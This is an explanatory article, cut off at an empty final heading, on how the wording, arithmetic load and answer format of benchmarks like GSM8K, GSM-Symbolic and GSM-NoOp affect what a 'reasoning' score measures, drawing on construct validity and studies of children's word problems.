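# How the wording and format of benchmark tasks change the reasoning ability a test measures

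## What a reasoning score contains besides reasoning

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, called items, with a scoring rule. People call a benchmark a reasoning benchmark when they read its score as a measure of how well a model reasons. But the score also changes with things that few would call reasoning, such as the phrasing of an item, the length of the sums or the required answer format. Researchers disagree about what these changes mean, and much of the disagreement concerns one benchmark and the tests that others have built from it.

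*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, an OpenAI benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by paid human writers, with 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. They presented the set as a probe of "informal reasoning ability" and thought the main difficulty was interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. From a final round of checks, they estimated that 1.7% of the problems contain serious errors or ambiguities, so even a perfect reasoner might score slightly below 100%.

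### One item and its four demands

The second problem in Hugging Face's public copy of GSM8K is about Weng, who earns $12 an hour babysitting and worked for 50 minutes yesterday. The task is to work out how much she earned. The reference solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute, then multiplies by 50 to get $10. A model has to do four things to be marked correct.

| Demand | In the Weng item | One way to fail |
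|---|---|---|
| Reading | Take $12 as a rate per hour and 50 as a number of minutes | Take $12 as the pay for the whole job |
| Planning (choosing the operations) | Set up 12 × 50/60 | Set up 12 × 50 |
| Calculating | Get 10 from 12 × 50/60 | Round 50/60 to 0.8 and get 9.6 |
| Answer form | Give 10 where the scorer looks for it, in a notation it accepts | Write "ten dollars" for a program that compares digits |

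Most people use "mathematical reasoning" to mean planning a solution, and perhaps some of the work of reading the problem, but the score depends only on the final number.

Teachers have used a similar breakdown on children since the 1970s. The Australian educator M. Anne Newman proposed that people solve a written mathematics problem in five stages: reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the text into mathematics), process skills and encoding of the answer. Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, interviewed 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia about their answers to 24 questions, three of which involved subtraction. On the bare calculation 940 − 586, 13% of the Malaysian answers and 33% of the Australian ones were wrong. Putting a similar calculation into words (950 pupils in a school, 587 present, how many absent?) made almost no difference, with 12% and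 33% wrong. In the third question, pupils had to work out how many boys were in a room of 20 children with four more girls than boys. Although the numbers were much smaller, 90% of the Malaysian answers and 59% of the Australian ones were wrong, and interviewers traced most of the errors to the transformation stage.

For these children, the arithmetic was mostly the easy part. Language models may not fail in the same places. Cobbe and colleagues report that their models often made calculation errors, which complicates a test meant to measure reasoning steps.

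Researchers can try to separate these demands by testing parts of a problem individually. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) do this with a lightly reworded Weng item in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* Besides posing the full problem, they ask for only the value of 12 × (50/60), which leaves out the story, and for only the expression, which leaves out the calculation. In another version, Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes, and the correct answer is x × (y/60). A model that can write the expression but doesn't get $10 has trouble with the arithmetic.

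### How a language model meets those demands

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often several letters or digits long. A long number may be split into two or three tokens, and adding a comma or a space can change where it is split. Notation can therefore affect a model's answers in ways that it would not affect a person's.

The prompt is the whole text that a model receives, including any instructions. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples before the question. The examples may help with the mathematics, but they also make the answer format easier to get right by showing what a finished answer should look like.

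A chain of thought consists of the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. For the problem about Weng, it might give the pay per minute first and then the total. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to write full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the same problems. A GSM8K score therefore means little unless one knows whether the model could write out its steps. The comparison doesn't show whether the written steps improved the planning or only the arithmetic.

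Testers also differ in how much they help models with arithmetic. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues added a calculator that worked out the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a particular notation, then inserted it into the solution. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of many models, uses the same problems but has the models do their own arithmetic and requires an exact match with the reference answer. Its scores therefore depend more on the models' ability to calculate.

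Even "exact match" scoring varies between programs. Cheng and colleagues' program takes the text after a marker of four hash signs and removes commas, dollar signs and units before comparing the number with the reference. A program that skipped the removal would mark "$10" wrong if the reference were "10".

### The score as a product

If a model must meet all four demands to get an item right, a simple model of its score is a product:

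P(correct) = P(reading) × P(planning) × P(calculating) × P(answer form)

In a made-up but plausible case, a model reads 99% of items correctly, plans correctly on 99%, calculates correctly on 90% and puts its answer in the right form on 97%. Multiplying these rates gives a score of about 86%. A reader who takes that score as the rate of sound reasoning will conclude that the model's reasoning fails on about 14 items in 100, when its planning fails on about one.

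A model that is good at arithmetic can still have a rate of only 0.90 for calculating. If it gets each operation right 98% of the time, it will get all the operations in a five-operation problem right about 90% of the time. When OpenAI announced GSM8K, Cobbe and Kosaraju made the general point that the problems are conceptually simple, but one subtle mistake can derail a whole solution.

The formula also shows why a falling score is hard to interpret. Suppose someone rewrites the items and the model's score drops from 86% to 78%. With everything else unchanged, a fall in the planning rate from 0.99 to 0.90 would cause that drop, and so would a fall in the calculating rate from 0.90 to 0.82. The first would be a decline in reasoning and the second a decline in arithmetic, but the total score alone can't distinguish them.

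Psychologists who study human test-takers have used products of this kind for decades. In *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, Embretson and Yang (2006) describe a version from 1980 in which each factor is the chance of success at one stage given that the previous stage was completed correctly. They contrast it with models in which a strong ability makes up for a weak one. Such compensation makes little sense when the stages depend on one another, since excellent arithmetic can't correct a wrong expression for Weng's pay.

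When the rates are conditional in this way, their product is exact for a test-taker who succeeds only by passing every stage. In practice, researchers tend to measure each skill separately and multiply the results, which simplifies by assuming that the failures are independent. They may not be, because items with tangled wording may also have the hardest arithmetic. In the example, the score would be 90% if all the failures fell on the same items and 85% if no two fell on the same item. The assumption therefore matters little for these rates, but it would matter more for a weaker model with several low rates.

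Luck can also affect the score. Embretson and Yang account for it with two more terms, one for the chance of passing an item after passing all its parts and one for the chance of passing it after failing at least one. On GSM8K, where the model has to supply a number, lucky guesses should be rare, although Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Lucky guesses are more likely on multiple-choice tests. If every failure in the example became a random guess among four options, the same model's score would rise from 86% to 89%.

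### Construct validity

The question of what a score measures predates AI benchmarks, and its vocabulary comes from psychological testing. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea. The paper defines a construct as an attribute that we suppose people have and assume their test performance reflects. Anxiety is one, and mathematical reasoning would be another. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the tester has to ask which constructs account for the differences in scores.

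"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation alone needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider that it may measure academic ambition instead. Choosing between these explanations requires further evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness or with the students' career aims.

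The construct validity of a benchmark is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure and not something else. In 1989 Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he stressed that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The same GSM8K questions might therefore support sound conclusions about twelve-year-olds and poor ones about language models.

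The Weng item illustrates what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, the part of the differences in scores that comes from anything other than the construct. It can make a test too hard, as when a science exam's prose is so dense that poor readers fail questions whose content they know. It can also make a test too easy, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. In AI, long sums may lower the score of a model that plans well. Memory may also raise a score. Hugging Face labels the Weng problem as part of GSM8K's training portion, so a model may have been trained on it and may produce the 10 from memory. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name formatting quirks and oddities in the answer key as other likely sources, and argue that a single total is not enough to tell which of them is at work. They want developers to publish results item by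 item.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct, which Messick called a "tricky and contentious" matter. He noted that skill in explaining mathematics might be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers had made it part of a broader ability that they called mathematical power. The same problem arises with arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the ability behind GSM8K as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Someone who takes this to mean the planning will want to correct the score for arithmetic errors, but someone who thinks it includes getting the sums right will not. These two people can agree on every number in the product above and still disagree about how well the model reasons.

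### Three views of a score that moves

Researchers often test a model by rewording items, which means changing the text while leaving the meaning and the correct answer alone. Some go further and put in new numbers, so that the answer changes but the method stays the same. Scores often move, and there are three main views of why that matters:

- Failure on the altered problems shows a lack of reasoning, because a model that had understood the original would solve the variant too. The best-known evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, a test that gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers.
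- The failures come largely from other demands of the test, such as calculation or answer form, and the planning may be sound. Cheng and colleagues argue this for arithmetic.
- The inconsistency is itself the finding, whatever its cause, because people who rely on a model will phrase the same question in different ways.

These views differ on four questions. The first is how much of the lost accuracy comes from arithmetic errors. If most of it does, the claim that models cannot reason loses much of its support. The second is how far layout, number notation and answer format can change a score while the problem stays the same. The third is whether a "reasoning" test measures reasoning, since its score may mostly reflect something else. The fourth is how much weight a result deserves when the organisation that reports it also built the test.

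## The view that failing reworded problems shows a lack of reasoning

Someone who knows how to work out Weng's pay for 50 minutes of babysitting can also work out Omar's pay for 40, because only the name and the arithmetic change. A model that solves the first problem but fails the second seems unlikely to have solved the first by knowing the method. It may instead have matched the text to similar problems in its training data and copied steps that happened to fit.

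Researchers at Apple made the best-known case for this view in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They stress novelty because a model could reach a familiar goal by remembering the solution or mimicking steps it has seen before.

In a revised version of the paper, they spell out what they expect of a "true reasoner". Let o be an original question and x the same question with only the names changed. Then:

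P(x correct | o correct) = 1

P(x correct | o incorrect) = 0

They compare this to a student who has mastered grade-school mathematics but no high-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the student would score 50%. It would be misleading to say the student has a 50% chance on each question, because they would get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people sometimes make careless mistakes, but they think this is very rare on simple questions, especially with scratch paper.

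### New names, numbers and clauses

To build GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times, which gave them 5,000 problems, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

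GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The prompt contained eight solved GSM8K problems and told the model to think step by step. Apart from the two o1 models, every model always chose the most likely next token, so the same text should produce the same answer each time. If one of these models solved one version of a problem but failed another, the change in the text was responsible.

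Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original 100 problems than on a typical set of variants. Google's Gemma2-9b scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Its scores on its best and worst sets of variants differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K test problems may have been in the models' training data. That would explain a higher score on the originals, but it wouldn't show how the models solve problems they haven't seen.

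Mirzadeh and colleagues call the drop negligible for GPT-4o, which went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and for Llama3-8b, whose instruction-trained version went from 74.0% to 74.6%. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a re-analysis by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 open models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. Changing only the names left average scores close to the originals, though scores still varied from set to set. Changing only the numbers lowered the averages and increased the variation, and changing both had the largest effect. The results for names are easier to interpret as evidence about reasoning, since a new name can't make the arithmetic harder, but they show a smaller effect than the results for numbers.

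Another experiment varied the number of clauses in the problems. In one problem, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Without the price cut, the problem is a single multiplication, 60 × 0.60 = $36. The first harder version adds a further cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, lowering the total to $24. The second also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, lowering the total to $18.

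The table shows the percentage scores of six models. The last column gives scores on GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant remark to each problem.

| Model | Original 100 | One clause fewer | GSM-Symbolic | One clause more | Two clauses more | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
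| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Extra clauses change how a problem must be solved, so even a good reasoner might do worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues base their argument on how quickly accuracy declines. The number of steps grows roughly in line with the number of clauses, but accuracy falls faster and faster, which they think fits pattern matching better than reasoning. As clauses were added, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by about 5 points, then 11, then 26.

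This is not convincing on its own. The second added clause in the phone problem brings in a comparison, a percentage and a subtraction, and Mirzadeh and colleagues note that clauses and steps don't match one to one. Also, o1-preview scored about the same on the easiest version (93.6%) as on the hardest (94.0%). Mirzadeh and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. After they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at such problems but worse at those with two.

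### Remarks with no bearing on the answer

The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation". In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

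Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. Even o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tend to turn remarks into mathematical operations regardless of context, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

They then tried to help the models with better examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, so a model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Some models hardly improved, while others that were much weaker on GSM8K did far better, perhaps because the task required only copying the examples. In another experiment, the eight examples were different problems with irrelevant remarks, and the solutions did not use the remarks. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

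### Familiar tasks under new rules

A year earlier, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested a bolder version of the same idea. They built 11 counterfactual tasks, each of which kept the general procedure of an ordinary task but changed the rules a model had to follow. They then compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on the ordinary and changed versions.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. We normally use base 10 and carry when a column reaches ten, but in base 9 we carry at nine. So 45 + 26 is 71 in base 10 but 72 in base 9, because 5 + 6 is one nine with two left over. Anyone who understands carrying should be able to adapt to a different base.

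A model might fail simply because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for instance, 18 is followed by 20. GPT-4's scores, in per cent, were:

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
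| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Next number (the check) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number in base 9, but it got most of the additions wrong. The other three models scored below 10% on base-9 addition and above 80% in base 10. They also gave the correct next number less often than GPT-4, so their addition failures are harder to interpret.

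Wu and colleagues admit that the bases may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs a symbol for ten. But these differences don't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8 than in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so a model will have seen more examples of them. The gap between bases 8 and 9 is better evidence that memory plays a role than the gap with base 10, since base 9 is closer than base 8 to ordinary arithmetic.

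A chess task gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether four-move openings were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the usual starting position and 53.6% of the time with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would give 50%. It correctly answered every check question about the new starting squares.

Their conclusion is milder than Mirzadeh and colleagues'. They think reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, and most scores on the changed tasks were above chance. The effect of the 16 examples supports their view, because a model with no grasp of carrying would probably not improve from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 after seeing a few sums. Later benchmarks have built on the idea. *A2RBench* (2026), for example, replaces familiar symbols in abstract puzzles with others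 and measures how much accuracy a model loses.

### Does an error rule out reasoning?

The argument depends on the assumption that a reasoner who can solve one version of a problem will solve all of them. This is true of a reasoner who never makes mistakes, but a person who understands percentages can still misread a line or forget to carry, and we don't usually conclude that they were never reasoning.

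This premise also underlies a statistical dispute. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic as a case study. They treated each answer as a draw with some probability of success, and argued that several of the paper's findings were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that an ideal reasoner's answers to a question it understands would not vary. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and leave readers to choose between the two views. But someone who doubts that reasoning must be free of errors has little reason to choose Mirzadeh and colleagues' view.

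The published scores allow a rough check of the two explanations. If Gemma2-9b-it had the same 79.1% chance of solving every problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points. If it always solved some templates and always failed the rest, the standard deviation would be zero. The actual figure was 3.0, so the model seems to solve some templates nearly every time and others only some of the time, which matches neither the ideal reasoner nor a coin.

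Either a partly reliable method or a collection of shallow patterns that covers most of the problems would produce this spread. The kinds of mistakes a model makes are better evidence of which it uses. A model that reasons but sometimes slips should make varied mistakes on the kiwi problem, while one that has learned to turn every number into an operation should keep subtracting five.

The line between pattern matching and reasoning is also unclear. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that models go beyond memorising words and can match "more abstract reasoning steps". A pattern that works for any wage and any number of minutes is hard to distinguish from a method. The difference may be how wide a range of problems the pattern covers, in which case models can have reasoning ability to different degrees.

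Finally, if a drop in accuracy on problems with new names and numbers is evidence against reasoning, GPT-4o's steady 95% on them should be evidence for it, or at least remove one reason to deny it. The case that the strongest models of 2024 could not reason therefore rested mostly on GSM-NoOp.

### Is the kiwi remark irrelevant?

People usually mention things for a reason, especially in school problems. A pupil who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may suspect that the teacher wants them left out. That pupil would be misjudging the teacher's intention, which is different from being unable to add.

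This defence is weaker for some GSM-NoOp problems than for others. In one, Liam buys school supplies and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are today's, so he owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which looks like a plain mistake. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might wonder why the question includes the donation.

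Research on whether irrelevant information makes word problems harder for people is mixed. According to *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard, irrelevant information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, a study of pupils in grades 3 to 6, found that problems with irrelevant numbers were not significantly harder than ordinary ones (p = 0.42). Neither used GSM-NoOp, so they don't show how many points people would lose on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim about what a student with real understanding would do is an expectation that they didn't test on students.

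Apple never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so later researchers had to write their own. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to write the remarks and two auditors to remove problems whose remarks were not irrelevant. One auditor kept 12% of the problems and the other kept 36%. On the problems that either auditor kept, the drops in accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so many problems removed, the test could have missed a small effect. The auditors often disagreed about which remarks qualified, and the low rates show how hard it is to write one that is both tempting and clearly irrelevant.

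Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, got a different result with another rebuilt set. They had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three irrelevant remarks for each template and chose one by hand. Adding the chosen remark lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 95.0% to 78.0%. Neutral sentences containing the same numbers lowered it only to 89.8%, and a clause that added a real step to the problem lowered it only to 91.2%.

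The choice of remarks and prompts seems to affect scores a great deal. Gemma-2-9b-it scored 22.3% on Apple's set and 55.6% on Qu and Gomes's. Qu and Gomes checked only a random sample of their finished problems, so some of their remarks may also be open to dispute.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama-3.3-70B's 80 successive layers the error arises. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral sentence but failed with a distracting one. At a chosen layer, they replaced its internal representation of the distracting problem with that of the neutral one, then let the remaining layers run. Up to layer 22, the swap fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. In separate experiments, the model's choice of operations became fixed over these same layers.

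This places the error in planning, and probably not in arithmetic. But Qu and Gomes reject the idea of a general breakdown. They identified 134 attention heads (small components that move information between parts of the text) that counteracted the distracting plan. When they doubled the output of these heads, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of random heads. The model already had at least part of the ability to ignore the remark, but it was too weak to prevent these errors.

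### Later models and new proofs

GSM-Symbolic and the counterfactual tasks tested models from 2023 and 2024. When Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that "current" language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning, they meant models that are now old. Others extended the claim to newer models. For example, after Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments, Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the latest reasoning models still could not reason reliably beyond their training data.

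Since then, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz,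 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

These results meet Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition of reasoning. The goal was novel, since nobody had a proof to copy, and the steps were logical, since a computer checked them. A checker only rejects bad steps, so someone or something still has to come up with the good ones, even if a model tries a huge number of familiar patterns and lets the checker throw out the failures. Alpöge did guide the early approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't make the rest of the proof recitation. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

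The proofs rule out the general claim that language models cannot reason, but they don't show that Gemma2-9b was reasoning about phone calls in 2024 or that today's models are reliable on easy problems. A model needs only one successful attempt to prove a theorem, while a benchmark counts every failure. A model could therefore prove a famous theorem and still be misled by an irrelevant detail in an easy problem, such as the size of a kiwi.

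### The form of the view that survives

A narrower claim is still defensible. If a model solves a problem in one form and predictably fails it in another that needs the same method, its success on the first form depended partly on something other than the method. This claim covers only that model and that kind of problem, and the dependence can be strong or weak. The evidence supports it only if the irrelevant change consistently produces errors, the new wording is clear to people, and harder arithmetic or a stricter answer format doesn't explain the difference.

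Some recent results point this way, though they don't all meet those conditions. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested models on 60 school problems in Bangla that contained irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models in the study, often used those details in their reasoning and reached wrong answers. The set is small, and the doubts about the kiwi problem apply here too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distracting text grew more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought but became less accurate. Longer distractors did not make the chains longer, so the models seem to have treated similar text as useful information.

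Formal logic provides the clearest example, because there is no teacher whose intentions a model could misjudge. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on problems made of many logical clauses. Shuffling the clauses significantly lowered accuracy in most settings, even though their order doesn't affect the answer. The researchers also doubled some problems from 50 clauses to 100 by adding a renamed copy of their clauses. Recognizing the repetition would have let the models skip half the work, but they rarely recognized it, and the doubled problems were about as hard for them as problems with 100 different clauses.

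## The view that such failures come from other demands of the test

A wrong answer shows only that a model failed to meet at least one of a test's demands. Some researchers think that in many of the reported failures, the unmet demand was something other than reasoning, such as arithmetic or answer format.

Their argument relies on a distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it under particular conditions. An exhausted speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Similarly, a model may have the reasoning ability to work out Weng's pay but still get the answer wrong because of a mistake in a long multiplication.

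Testers have to infer competence from performance, and failures are harder to interpret than successes. Unless it gets lucky or remembers the answer, a model must meet every demand of a task to answer correctly, so a wrong answer may mean that it missed only one of them.

### Birds and worms

Child psychologists debated this decades before anyone tested a language model. In 1983, Hudson told kindergarten children about five birds and three worms and worded the question in two ways, both with the answer two. Only 25% answered correctly when asked how many more birds than worms there were, compared with 96% when asked how many birds "won't get a worm".

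Hudson's explanation was that young children misunderstand the phrase "how many more than". If so, the 25% is a poor measure of whether they can compare two small sets.

De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win tried a similar change on older children in 1985. Their standard problem gave Pete eight apples and Ann three, and asked how many more Pete had. The reworded version had eight riders and three horses, and asked how many riders would not get a horse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies, as Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020) report them in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*.

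| Children | Study | "How many more" | "Won't get" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | Hudson | 25 | 96 |
| First grade | De Corte and colleagues | 47 | 70 |
| Second grade | De Corte and colleagues | 76 | 90 |

The kindergarteners' 96% doesn't mean that they were better than the first graders, because the two studies used different problems.

Other experiments also point to language. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (1988), Cummins and colleagues attribute much of children's difficulty with word problems to abstract or ambiguous wording. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite that study's finding that only 27% of pupils could say how many fewer marbles John had than Mary when Mary had six and John had two, but all could solve 6 − 2. Calculation was not the obstacle, but writing "6 − 2" also tells the child which operation to use, so the comparison can't separate trouble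 with reading from trouble with planning.

Adding a single word to a question can help children answer it. McGarrigle and colleagues showed six-year-olds four cows lying down, three of them black. The children did better when asked whether there were more black cows or more "sleeping" cows than when the question left out "sleeping". *The class inclusion question* explains that the extra word makes it clearer that the second group includes all the cows.

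But an easier wording may also remove some of the mathematics. Gros and colleagues point out that children know birds eat worms, so the "won't get" question prompts them to pair each worm with a bird and count the birds left over. They can do this without knowing that subtraction gives the difference between two sets, which the "how many more" question may require. Hudson's result shows that most kindergarteners could match and count. Whether it shows that they could already compare quantities depends on whether comparing also requires that knowledge of subtraction.

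### Task demands in language models

Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They informally define a task demand as a feature of a task that creates challenges unrelated to the ability under test, and they distinguish it from difficulty. In a test of arithmetic, bigger numbers make the task more difficult, while putting the sum into a story changes its demands. In a test of planning, bigger numbers would be a demand, because arithmetic isn't the ability being tested.

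Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the answer that comes to mind. Under the more demanding method, the model had to write the answer. Under the less demanding one, they only checked whether the model gave a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. They tested grammar either by asking the model which of two sentences was more correct or by comparing the probabilities it gave them.

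The less demanding methods generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This pattern was statistically significant for completing digit patterns, predicting words and judging grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. In the Pythia family of models, the gap mostly did not shrink with size. Hu and Frank also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. Its ability to complete digit patterns and predict words showed up earlier in training with the less demanding method.

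The models in these results were small, dated from 2024 or earlier, and had not been trained to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they had trouble with questions about sentences. Using these models affects the size of the gaps but not the general point.

A less demanding test can also overstate a model's ability, since someone guessing between $1.50 and $3 will be right half the time. Hu and Frank found that the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one but much preferred other, stranger answers. Their slight preference for the correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability to solve the problem.

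Whether weaker test-takers suffer more also depends on the scale. De Corte and colleagues' rewording raised first graders' scores by 23 points and second graders' by 14, so the younger children gained more in points. Hu and Frank measured most of their gaps using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that scale, the benefit was no smaller for second graders, whose odds of success were multiplied by about 2.8, compared with about 2.6 for first graders.

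### Four puzzles and a collapse

The largest public argument about task demands began in June 2025, when Apple researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used puzzles because they could enlarge them without changing the rules. In the table, N is the puzzle's size.

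| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
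| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

The prompt explained the rules and asked for a complete list of moves. A program then played through the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

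Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face "fundamental barriers".

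### How long a correct answer has to be

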